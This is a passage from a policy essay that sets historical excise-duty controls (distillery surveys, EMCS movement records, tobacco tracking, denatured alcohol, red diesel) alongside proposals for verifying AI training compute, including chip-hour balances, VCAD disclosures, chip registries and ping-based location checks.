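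Suppose he secretly draws off 200 gallons during the second distillation. The last figure falls to 880, but he still pays on 1,045, the figure from the low wines, so he saves the duty on only 35 gallons. If he draws them off earlier, before an officer measures the low wines, he pays on 1,000 and saves the duty on 80.

To do much better, the distiller would have to falsify the figures for the wash as well. The Act made this difficult by requiring him to brew and distil in separate periods, so that officers could measure all the wash before any of it reached the still. He also had to declare the density and depth of the wort in each vessel. If the quantity later rose more than 5% above the officer's measurement, the Act treated everything in the vessel as new and taxed it again.

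Officers could check the wort's original density even after its sugar had fermented. They distilled a sample of the wash, topped up both the spirit and the leftover liquid with water to the sample's original volume, and measured the density of each. They then used a table in the Act to calculate the original density from these measurements.

Honest measurements rarely agree exactly, so the Act also said how far they could differ.

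| Comparison | Difference allowed | Penalty beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity of wort against the declaration | 5% over | £200 |
| Original density, calculated from a sample, against the declaration | 2 degrees over | £200, plus sixpence a gallon |
| Spirit from a test distillation against the wash estimate | 25% over | £200, plus sixpence a gallon |
| Spirit in the store against the officer's account | 0.5% over or 3% under | £1 for each gallon of difference |

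The 25% allowance shows how rough the wash estimate was. It worked as a minimum, and the later measurements supplied the precision.

### The American capacity survey

The U.S. Congress's 1868 Act also required a tax assessor and a skilled assistant to survey each distillery and determine its "true producing capacity". The distiller received a copy of their report, and the commissioner of internal revenue could order another survey if he thought the first was wrong.

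The distiller also had to keep two daily books. One recorded the grain he bought, who sold it and how it arrived, along with fuel, repairs and the name of everyone who worked there. The other recorded the grain he used, the contents of each tub and the spirit he made. He sent in a sworn return three times a month. The storekeeper kept his own account of much the same things, so the assessor could check the distiller's books against it.

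Once a month, the assessor calculated how much spirit the materials should have produced. He had to count every 45 gallons of grain mash as at least one bushel of grain. If the distiller had reported too little, he owed 50 cents for each missing proof gallon, plus $4 for every 40-gallon cask. The total could not be less than 80% of the surveyed capacity, regardless of the materials used.

Suppose a distillery can make 10,000 proof gallons a month and its owner reports 6,000. The tubs held 90,000 gallons of mash, which counts as 2,000 bushels. If a bushel makes 3.5 proof gallons, he should have reported 7,000. But 80% of capacity is 8,000, so the assessor charges him for another 2,000 gallons rather than 1,000. He owes another $1,000 in tax and $200 for 50 casks, in addition to the $3,000 he already owed.

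The minimum's great advantage was that it did not depend on the monthly records. A distiller who bribed the storekeeper to copy his false figures still had to pay on 8,000 gallons. But if he was making 10,000, he could hide the other 2,000, and he had a good reason to make his plant look slow on the day of the survey. The rule was also harsh on an honest distiller with a broken still or too little grain, who could owe tax on spirit he never made.

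A compute law should not copy the assumed minimum. If an operator's chips were idle for a month, assuming they ran at 80% of capacity would record operations that never happened. The capacity survey is more useful because a regulator can compare it with meter readings.

### A balance for a data centre

For a data centre, the comparison is a subtraction:

unexplained difference = measured busy chip-hours − verified declared chip-hours

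For example, a site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available over 30 days. Meters show that the chips were busy 92% of the time, or 66.24 million chip-hours. The operator declares 63 million, which an inspector verifies, leaving 3.24 million unexplained.

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is 40% of a peak speed of 10^15, those hours could supply about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a little under half the European threshold and about 5% of the American one.

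The gap is only about 5% of the busy hours, so fairly small errors in either of the two large numbers can change it a lot.

| Case | Unexplained chip-hours | Operations they could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 3.24 million | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| Chips busy 90% of the time | 1.8 million | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Chips busy 94% of the time | 4.68 million | 6.7 × 10^24 |
| Inspector gives no credit for recomputation | 10.74 million | 1.5 × 10^25 |
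| All the unexplained hours are on chips 2.5 times as fast | 3.24 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |

Idle time is hard to account for because "busy" can mean several things. A chip may be switched on and assigned to a job while it waits for data or is held up by a faulty neighbouring chip. An operator who bills by reservation would call it busy, but its power draw might suggest that it is idle. When a training run crashes, the developer restarts it from the last saved snapshot and repeats the lost work. The chips were also busy the first time, but the record of the finished run may omit those hours.

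A new chip can do several times as much computation in an hour as an old one. If 20,000 of the site's chips were 2.5 times as fast as the rest, those chips could account for all the unexplained hours, in which case the gap would exceed the European threshold. The regulator should therefore subtract declared use from capacity separately for each type of chip, and convert only the remainders into computation.

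Recomputation is the hardest of the three problems, and it arises because an inspector cannot accept the operator's word for how many chip-hours each job took. An operator that declares 10 million chip-hours for a job that needed 7 million can use the other 3 million for undeclared work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to deal with this. One is to calculate how many chip-hours the declared work would have taken if run efficiently, and credit only that many. It is hard to decide what counts as efficient. Suppose 30 million of the site's declared chip-hours went on training with full recomputation, in which a quarter of the operations were repeats. An inspector who credits only the operations the model strictly needed will recognise 22.5 million hours, and the gap will more than triple even though the operator has been honest.

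Another method is to estimate the chips' total operations from their power use and cap the ratio of total operations to necessary ones. Full recomputation needs a ratio of 8 to 6, or 1.33. A cap of 1 would effectively ban recomputation, which Baker and colleagues say would make training much less efficient. But with a cap of 1.33, a developer that recomputed nothing could hide work equal to a third of what it declared.

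Power use is also an awkward measure of operations because it depends on the number format, the clock speed, the cooling and the age of the chip. Weather matters too. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. A 2% error in the site's busy hours would be 1.3 million chip-hours, or 40% of the gap.

The last method checks whether the pattern of power use matches the declared work. The classifiers in the previous section had not faced people trying to disguise their jobs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) has since tested this on a GPU, the most common type of AI chip. Kimpson used a coil around the supply cable to record 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training or running inference. He then fitted a model only to the permitted work, which was idle time and inference, so that it would flag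 anything unfamiliar.

The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. When he hid training among declared inference, a continuous monitor caught all 188 episodes, with a typical delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

At that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would raise about 8 million false alarms in 30 days. A large training run needs thousands of chips, so an inspector could probably ignore most of these by looking only for alarms that occur on many chips at the same time.

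The reference recording is a more serious weakness. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of later idle time, so the mistake was obvious. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training and still raise no alarm on declared work. The 1868 survey had a similar weakness, because a distiller who deceived the surveyors once would benefit every month. An inspector should therefore supervise the recording and repeat it at short notice.

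### Checking that declared work happened

The balance cannot show that the declared work is real. If an operator invents 5% of its 63 million declared chip-hours, the subtraction will not reveal the 3.15 million it has hidden, which is nearly as many as the whole gap. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats the correctness and completeness of a country's nuclear declarations as separate questions. Baker and colleagues divide the problem for AI in much the same way.

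To check a declaration, an inspector can re-run segments of the work between saved snapshots, as in the training proofs described earlier. The inspector chooses the segments at random after the developer has submitted the record. If 5% of the segments are misreported and re-running a misreported segment always exposes it, a sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one. If only 1% are misreported, the chance falls to 63%.

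But a stretch that repeats correctly could still be part of a fake record. Baker and colleagues explain that the inspector also has to rule out ways of producing a convincing record without doing the declared training. One safeguard is to require random starting parameters and a random data order, so that the developer cannot choose either to reach a predetermined result. Another is to test whether each snapshot has memorised the data it supposedly saw last, as real models tend to. Inspectors also need checks that take little compute and can be run on every stretch, because a random sample could miss a record that is false at only a few points.

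These safeguards have gaps. Random ordering does not work when a model generates its own training data during training, as in some reinforcement learning, where the model learns by trial and error. A dishonest developer could write code that appears to train a model but only loads the answer. Honest results can also differ slightly because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so the inspector has to decide how close a match must be. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have run only limited experiments on these methods.

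Inference is easier to repeat exactly if the operator records the random choices and groups the requests the same way each time. An inspector could then regenerate a sample of answers. The operator would have to store users' prompts for this, which raises privacy concerns. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of inference.

Re-running and the balance support each other. Re-running verifies the declarations that the balance depends on, and a fake training record is harder to produce if the balance shows that the developer had little spare compute.

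In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a scheme in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, inspectors verify the entries, partly by re-running work, and the operator then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Because the scheme is meant for rival governments, the re-running would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A national regulator checking companies under its own laws should find this easier, because it can send inspectors and punish companies that refuse them.

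Developers can spread training over many sites, so inspectors may have to monitor even clusters of about 5,000 chips. The comparison of declared use with capacity covers only the sites a regulator knows about, so it still depends on a register and a way to track the chips.

Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers had yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. In the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a LessWrong writer who says he is not an expert, still described the technical tools as not ready to deploy on 1 December 2026.

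### Checks that need no new equipment

A European regulator could start with the information it can already demand. Erben and colleagues suggest asking developers to estimate training compute from both the hardware and the model's design, then comparing the results. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, but Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance.

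That leaves a wide range in which a difference is too big to be normal but too small to count as evidence. A developer could report 3 × 10^25 FLOP from the hardware and 9 × 10^24 from the model's design. These figures fall on opposite sides of the European threshold but differ by a factor of only about 3.3. The British rule would work better here. The higher figure should count unless the developer can explain the difference, for instance by documenting its recomputation.

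Erben and colleagues admit that this comparison would not detect fraud, because both estimates use the developer's numbers, which the developer could falsify consistently. They suggest adding an estimate based on the energy used in training and, where the developer rents its chips, checking the cloud company's records. European law might not cover those records, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Developers could instead provide them voluntarily as proof of compliance.

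The study also describes a method similar to the officers' test for the original density of wort. A regulator could use scaling laws in reverse to estimate a model's training compute from its performance. This could be a useful spot check on models with declared totals far below the threshold. But as algorithms improve, a model might perform surprisingly well because its developer trained it efficiently, not because the developer underreported its compute.

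To find undeclared training runs, Erben and colleagues propose that cloud companies identify their largest customers and that regulators map large computing clusters. They cite the revoked US executive order, which set the reporting threshold for clusters at a peak speed of 10^20 operations a second. The 100,000-chip site would be exactly at that threshold.

### The VCAD ledger

In November 2026, two publications proposed turning this sort of accounting into a regular public report. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gave the proposal its name, usually shortened to VCAD. Companies would report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would have to check that the compute they could see was used as reported, and that the company was not using any other compute.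 Lifland wants AI companies to slow down the development of more capable models, and argues that nearly any agreement to do so would need this information.

Dean and Larsen set out the procedure a week later. It begins with a database that records the chip-hours, chip type, time and user for each job. For inference jobs, the database also lists the model, the number of tokens and whether the output will be used in training. For research jobs, it lists the code and datasets, any other jobs the job started, and the AI agent that launched it, if any. An auditor could use these links to trace a large project that the company had run as hundreds of small jobs.

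The company then adds up the hours in a common unit, sorts them by purpose (which has its own difficulties), and estimates how much capacity was idle. Idle capacity includes spare chips, downtime and racks not yet in operation. Dean and Larsen give an example of the result.

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) that makes models more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
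| Serving customers, where the output also feeds into training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

A table like this always adds up to 100%, so the total can't show whether the declaration is accurate. The operator of the 100,000-chip site could account for every hour by declaring 12.5% of its capacity idle, when meters show only 8%. Auditors would have to measure idle time themselves instead of accepting the remainder as idle.

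Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a report every two weeks, which a third-party auditor would verify. The auditor would need to be independent of the company. The report would explain the methods, list discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, estimate the error rate and describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company says do not make its models more capable. They would first include it in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move it into financial disclosures or another channel with serious penalties for false statements.

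They do not think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%. This estimate is for a system nobody has tried, so the real error could be considerably larger.

Even a 6% margin of error would be good enough for their main purpose. In their example, a slowdown would cut the share of compute going to more capable models from 66% to 20%, and an auditor could hardly miss a change that large. That margin is less helpful for enforcing a compute threshold. At the 100,000-chip site, 6% of capacity is 4.32 million chip-hours, or about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the 3.24 million unexplained chip-hours would be within the margin of error.

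### Acting on a gap

If a distiller's return fell short, the distiller paid the difference, and the American assessor did not have to prove that any spirit had been hidden. This is reasonable for a tax, where a mistake costs the distiller some money. But an unexplained gap between a data centre's declared use and its capacity is weaker evidence, and the possible responses are more drastic.

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps. The inspector would first ask for an explanation, which might be as simple as a crashed job. If the explanation was not convincing, the inspector could re-run more of the declared work or interview more staff, and then ask for access to normally confidential information. In an extreme case, the inspector could demand that the operator switch off the chips during the investigation. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour used earlier, a pause would cost the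 100,000-chip site $4.8 million a day, so it should be very rare.

The British rule for missing stock is a good model for the early steps. An officer ignored a shortage of up to 3%. Beyond that, the distiller had to pay unless he could satisfy the commissioners that there had been no fraud. A regulator could publish the gap between declared use and capacity that it would tolerate for each type of chip, and require the operator to explain anything larger. It should also keep a running total of these gaps, because an operator that knows the limit could stay just below it every month.

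## Tracking goods and chips from maker to user

A regulator has to know which chips are in a data centre to compare its declared use with its capacity. A chip can leave a registered site, or never reach the one on the invoice. Excise offices face a similar problem with alcohol and tobacco, which traders may move between warehouses before anyone has paid the duty. If a lorry disappears on the way, the state loses that duty.

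### An untaxed load of gin

Suppose an Irish distiller sends a lorry-load of gin to a warehouse in Denmark. Nobody owes duty during the journey, and Denmark will collect it when the gin leaves the warehouse for sale.

An Irish distiller sending spirits to a Danish warehouse first provides a financial guarantee for the duty. He then fills in an electronic document in the Excise Movement and Control System (EMCS), which has more than 190,000 business users, according to the European Commission. The Irish tax authority checks both firms against a register of authorised traders and returns the document with a reference code, after which the lorry can leave. The Irish authority also sends the document to its Danish counterpart, which forwards it to the warehouse.

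When the gin arrives, the warehouse has to compare it with the document. The *EMCS user guide* from Skat, the Danish tax authority, gives the warehouse five business days to report what it received, including any shortage. The report goes back through both authorities to the distiller, who can then close the record (called discharging the movement) and recover his guarantee.

The system's main strength is that the distiller cannot close the record himself. Its weakness is that it relies entirely on the warehouse's report, and no official has to see the gin.

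### Forged receipts in the 1990s

Before EMCS, the document was on paper, and the receiving warehouse had to stamp a copy and return it to the sender. The National Audit Office's *Losses to the Revenue from Frauds on Alcohol Duty* (2001) describes how badly this worked in Britain. The British customs service stopped keeping officers regularly at excise warehouses in January 1993, when routine border checks within the European Union ended.

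Criminals bought alcohol supposedly for export to Spain, Italy, France or Germany, sold it in Britain and sent back a copy of the form with a forged stamp. They could easily find the details of a real foreign warehouse to put on it. Customs cross-checked only a small proportion of the forms. Even a genuine one could take six months to come back, so the sellers were gone by the time an officer looked into a load.

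The guarantees did not help either. Each covered the duty on a single load, however many loads the trader sent. The duty on a trailer of spirits was about £100,000, but one warehouse accounted for about £350 million of the losses, equal to the duty on about 3,500 trailers.

| Year | Diverted to the UK market (£ million) | Diverted to overseas markets (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–94 | 0.2 | None identified |
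| 1994–95 | 9.3 | 37.0 |
| 1995–96 | 85.0 | 52.7 |
| 1996–97 | 208.5 | 126.3 |
| 1997–98 | 339.0 | None identified |
| 1998–99 | 12.6 | None identified |
| 1999–2000 | 13.4 | None identified |
| Total | 668.0 | 216.0 |

These are only the losses that investigators identified, and nobody had a reliable estimate of the rest. Some of them arose because investigators often let suspicious loads go, hoping to convict the organisers. They won more than 100 prosecutions, but the courts confiscated little more than £23 million, less than 3% of the losses.

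The sudden fall in 1998–99 was probably a real improvement, although the table would not show undetected fraud. From April 1997, Customs assigned 130 extra staff-years to disrupting diversion, and in October it allowed any officer to delay a suspect load. Registration of warehouse keepers and owners of goods became compulsory only in October 1999, too late to explain the fall, so stopping lorries seems to have done more to reduce fraud than improving the paperwork.

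### An electronic record that nobody was watching

Under EMCS, a forged stamp can no longer prove delivery, because a registered trader must submit the receipt through a tax authority. But a dishonest warehouse can still report receiving a load that never arrived.

Criminals can also use one document several times. Suppose the document allows three days for a one-day trip. The driver delivers the first load to an illegal wholesaler, then goes back for an identical load and carries it under the same document. If he takes the last load to the right warehouse, the receipt is genuine and the record closes normally. An officer who stops him on any trip will find valid papers. *Excise Movement Control System*, a British government guide, lets senders enter a journey time of up to 92 days.

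Britain planned to limit journey times for this reason, but had not yet done so when the National Audit Office's *Renewed Alcohol Strategy* (2012) reviewed its progress. The tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), ran EMCS to help trade rather than catch fraud, and could not yet download the data for detailed analysis. When it called in guarantees, it recovered less than 16% of the duty due.

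The tribunal case *HMRC v Logfret UK Ltd* illustrates this. No receipt was ever recorded for a load that left a warehouse in August 2011 with £37,950 of suspended duty, or for loads from October 2012 and June 2013. An HMRC officer became aware of these open records only in May 2014. The receipt for another June 2013 load was recorded that same month, 11 months late. Logfret had guaranteed the duty on all four loads but had no access to EMCS, so it could not have used the system to discover the problem. Automatically querying every late receipt would have cost little.

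By then the main fraud had already changed. Criminals sent British beer to warehouses just across the Channel, released it onto the European market and smuggled it back. The EMCS record could be accurate because the fraud started after delivery. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC put the total loss from alcohol fraud at up to £1.2 billion in 2009–10. In a later strategy, HMRC still described bringing drinks back from the near-continent as the biggest problem.

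### A code on every packet

An inspector who finds a single bottle in a shop can check it for a tax stamp, and a bottle without one is suspect. A document for a whole load does not help with this check. Britain introduced tax stamps for spirits in 2006 and abolished them in 2025.

Tobacco "track and trace" systems go further by giving each packet its own code. The factory records which packets go into which carton, which cartons go into which case, and so on up to the pallet. A warehouse can then scan one pallet and update the records of thousands of packets. Police who seize a packet can look up its last recorded owner. If two packets carry the same code, at least one is fake.

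The World Health Organization's Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, in force since 2018, requires its member countries to set up systems for tracking tobacco products. The records must include where and when each packet was made, the first customer, and the intended country of retail sale.

The main dispute has been over who runs the system. Philip Morris International developed a code called Codentify and licensed it to its main competitors. Health campaigners objected because governments had accused large tobacco companies of supplying smugglers, and in 2004 Philip Morris had agreed to pay about $1.25 billion to settle a dispute with the EU over smuggling. The protocol forbids governments to delegate their tracing duties to the industry. In the EU's own system, independent bodies issue the codes, but manufacturers contract with the companies that store the data, with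 the Commission's approval. Critics think this leaves the industry too much influence. But manufacturers own the production lines, so they have to be involved in printing the codes.

There is little good evidence that tracing reduces illicit sales. California introduced encrypted cigarette stamps in 2005, and state officials estimated that evasion fell by more than a third. But the state had also begun licensing tobacco sellers and inspecting shops, so the decline cannot be attributed to the stamps alone.

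The British evidence is mixed too. The National Audit Office reported that stamps had helped against spirits fraud, but that criminals had moved to beer and wine, where controls were weaker. HMRC's upper estimate of the tax loss in 2009–10 was £440 million for spirits and £800 million for beer, though brewers disputed the beer figure. Fraud in other drinks probably offset some of the benefit of stamping spirits. A registry that covered only the best-known chip models could likewise shift evasion to other chips.

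### How many chips have gone missing

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the research centre CSET, gives an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

The interview does not name the estimate's source, but it is most likely Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has a median of 466,000 chips and a 90% range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk is a less likely source because it estimated 378,000 chips. Its other figure, 452,000, is closer to the interview's but is in H100 equivalents.

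Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first method added up the chips in criminal indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents, then adjusted down for allegations that might be false and up for smuggling that nobody had noticed. This gave a median of 530,000 H100 equivalents. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by how much each one sold, which gave a median of 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000.

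The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the same cases probably appear in both. The first estimate also depends on a guess about how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI used a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25% based partly on research into tax evasion. Excise offices have the same trouble estimating their own losses, even though they have been doing it for much longer.

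Smugglers have many chances to divert a chip. Feldgoise explains to Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and intermediaries in Southeast Asia.

One of the largest cases in Epoch AI's list came from a stock check. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 may have an innocent explanation, and nobody has proved that the chips went to China, but a registry should reveal discrepancies like this.

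### A registry of chips

A chip registry could work much like EMCS. The maker would give each chip a unique identity and report its first buyer. For each later transfer, the seller would open an entry and the buyer would have to confirm receipt. The regulator would investigate any entry that stayed open too long. The final user would report where it installed the chip, which would link the chip to the register of data centres.

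The registry should record the owner and the location separately, because a chip can change hands without moving and move without changing hands.

Chip retirements need careful checking because an owner could hide a working chip by reporting that it broke. Excise warehouses have long had to account for breakages for the same reason. If 5% of the chips at a 100,000-chip site failed in a year, the owner would have to account for 5,000 dead chips. The owner could return them to the maker, or an inspector could watch a recycling company destroy them, and either would be better than accepting a list of serial numbers.

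The tobacco dispute suggests that the chip maker should issue the identities but not control the records. Nvidia earns money on a chip whether or not it later reaches China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Both are reasons for a regulator not to rely on Nvidia to look for smuggling.

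A deposit to guarantee that chips arrive would have to be large. Epoch AI's figures for a case involving the server maker Supermicro, about 80,000 chips worth $2.5 billion, imply a price of roughly $31,000 per chip. If smuggled chips sell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price, as Epoch AI suggests they can, the smuggler makes about $16,000 to $31,000 on each. A smaller deposit could leave smuggling profitable even if the government kept the money every time. But at $31,000 per chip, an honest buyer of 100,000 chips would have to tie up $3.1 billion until they arrived. Requiring deposits might make sense for unknown resellers, but not for every sale.

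### Checking location by signal delay

A buyer can falsely confirm that a chip arrived, just as a warehouse can with gin, but a chip can also send its own signal. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took.

Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore queries a chip and gets a reply after 6 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 600 kilometres each way, so the chip could be in Singapore or southern Malaysia but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A round trip to Shenzhen would take over 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

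A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed up the signal, so he can make the chip seem further away but not nearer. This is why *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, describes timing the reply as harder to fool than GPS, though much less precise. Every extra millisecond in the round trip adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish between data centres in neighbouring towns.

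IAPS estimated that a software version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. At the Supermicro price, $1 million would buy about 32 chips.

CSET compared ping-based checks with physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software and other ways of locating chips, such as GPS. It asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concluded that only ping-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of these two methods. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. CSET recommends ping-based checks with a small number of inspections.

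The result is very one-sided, but it comes from a model, and real smugglers would adapt. Feldgoise himself says that ping-based checks have "serious limitations" and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

The server identifies the chip by its key, so if someone with physical access extracted the key, the server could no longer be sure which machine had replied. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

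A bigger problem is that the method doesn't cover chips that are offline. A chip in a crate cannot reply, so the method gives little information during shipping and storage, as IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes. As an earlier part explained, chips equivalent to at least 4 million H100s had been sold but were not yet running at the end of 2025, about six times Epoch AI's central estimate of all smuggled computing power. A regulator therefore could not treat every chip that failed to reply as stolen. It would need to know when each chip was due to start running, and send someone to check if it stayed offline for too long.

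### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some of this for exported chips. It would allow inspections, company statements or ping-based checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account.

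These options differ enormously in strength. A company's statement about where its chips are is little better than the stamped paper of the 1990s.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to start requiring a security mechanism on exported chips. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, which does not mean random ones, and an owner who knows the date can prepare.

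On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026, quoting Politico). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach three of them. Congress passes this bill every year, so the Chip Security Act had a good chance of becoming law, but the final text had not appeared by 4 December.

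Even if it passes, the March version would be of limited use for counting training compute. It applies to chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, so it would not cover the chips that American developers use in the United States.

### What custody leaves out

An excise office has no further interest in a bottle of gin once the duty is paid and the gin is drunk, but a chip only starts to matter to a compute regulator when it reaches its user, and it may then work for years. At the 40% utilisation used earlier, 8,000 chips could perform about 10^26 operations in a year. The registry entries would be the same whether the chips did this in one training run above the American threshold or by answering customers' questions.

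A chip's user does not have to be in the same country as the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips is a Mirage*, an opinion piece against the bill, points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The piece goes too far in concluding that tracking is not feasible at scale, given what CSET found about ping-based checks, but its point about remote use is right. Epoch AI leaves such use out of its smuggling estimate because American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips abroad, with some restrictions. When xAI agreed to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic, none of the chips had to move or change owner.

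A regulator would still need records from cloud providers and developers to find out what the chips computed. The registry could make those records harder to falsify if each usage log entry had to identify the chips used. An auditor could then check that the chips existed and were at the site in question, and that nobody had assigned the same chip to two jobs at once.

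## Exempt uses and false classification

A chip registry can show where a chip is, but not what it is being used for. Excise offices face the same difficulty with products that have both taxed and untaxed uses. Alcohol goes into whisky and varnish, and diesel fuels lorries and heats houses. Anyone who buys the product untaxed for an exempt use and then puts it to a taxed one evades the tax.

When the quantity on a form is correct but the stated use is false, better meters do not help. Excise offices have instead tried making the exempt product unfit for the taxed use, or dyeing it so that inspectors can recognise it later.

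### Making alcohol undrinkable

From 1855 Britain let manufacturers use duty-free spirit if it contained wood naphtha, a foul-tasting and poisonous liquid distilled from wood. The United States passed a similar law in 1906. A standard American recipe added ten gallons of wood alcohol (methanol) and half a gallon of benzine, a petroleum solvent, to every 100 gallons of alcohol. The mixture, called denatured alcohol, could still fuel lamps and dissolve varnish.

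Heavily denatured alcohol was unsuitable for perfume or hair tonic. The government therefore approved milder denaturing recipes for particular trades and controlled those with permits and records. It had to rely more on this paperwork when a recipe left the alcohol more usable for honest users.

Before 1920, a drinker could buy legal whisky, so someone who diverted industrial alcohol could gain little more than the unpaid tax. Prohibition removed the legal competition but left industrial alcohol on sale. Bootleggers set up sham toiletry companies to get permits, hired chemists to remove the denaturants, or paid plants to leave them out. Officials' estimates of the amount diverted in the mid-1920s ranged from roughly 15 million to 60 million gallons a year. Production figures could not show which estimate was right because legitimate demand was growing too, partly from drivers who used denatured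 alcohol as antifreeze.

The government responded with harsher denaturing formulas, and announced in December 1926 that it would double the wood alcohol in a common one. The bootleggers' chemists did not always remove all of it. Bad liquor killed thousands of people during Prohibition, although nobody knows how many of them had drunk denatured industrial alcohol.

### Red diesel

Spoiling does not work for diesel, because an additive that stopped a lorry would also stop a tractor, and farm use is exempt. American rules have instead required red dye in untaxed diesel since October 1993, and suppliers add it before delivery. Federal regulations call for the equivalent of 3.9 pounds of a standard dye per thousand barrels (42,000 gallons), which does not affect how a tractor or furnace runs.

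Before the dye, an auditor had to trace invoices to show that a lorry was burning heating oil. Now an inspector can take a fuel sample at the roadside and look for the dye. The penalty is $1,000 or $10 a gallon, whichever is greater. Peters put the evaded diesel taxes at 45 cents a gallon, so a driver who fills a 100-gallon tank with dyed fuel saves $45. He loses money on average if inspectors catch more than about one such tank in 22.

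Marion and Muehlegger (2008), in *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation*, used state sales data to study the effect of introducing the dye. Sales of diesel rose by 26%, while sales of untaxed heating oil fell by a similar amount. Such a large shift within a single month is hard to explain except by earlier tax evasion. If all the extra diesel had previously escaped tax, about a fifth of the diesel used on the road had been untaxed.

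New sulphur limits for road diesel took effect in October 1993, at the same time as the dye, and the duty point moved to the terminal three months later. Marion and Muehlegger found larger effects in states with higher taxes, which suggests that evasion fell, but either the dye or the new duty point could have caused that. They also found larger effects where audits were likely to be expensive, which fits the dye better because its main advantage was that inspectors could check fuel by sight instead of by audit.

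In the working-paper version, Marion and Muehlegger estimate that a 10% increase in the tax rate raised revenue by about 6% before the dye was introduced, and would have raised it by 8.5% without evasion.

Evaders then looked for undyed fuels. Sales of kerosene and jet fuel, which can stand in for diesel, rose after the dye rule began, and sales responded to prices and taxes in ways that also suggested new methods of evasion. Congress brought kerosene under similar rules in 1998. In Britain and Ireland, which also dye untaxed diesel, criminals learned to remove the dye, and in 2015 the two governments added a new marker that was harder to remove.

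### One chip, several jobs

Developers use AI chips to train models, test them, answer customers' queries and generate data for later training. Compute thresholds apply to training, so a developer near a threshold benefits from recording some of its training as another use.

The gain from false classification would be much larger under some proposals for slowing AI down. IFP, a think tank, suggests that if automated AI research passed a danger threshold, governments should encourage companies to move resources from the risky work to other uses, including inference. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a blunter option, a temporary pause during which companies might have to use all their compute for inference. Either plan would require someone to distinguish inference from training.

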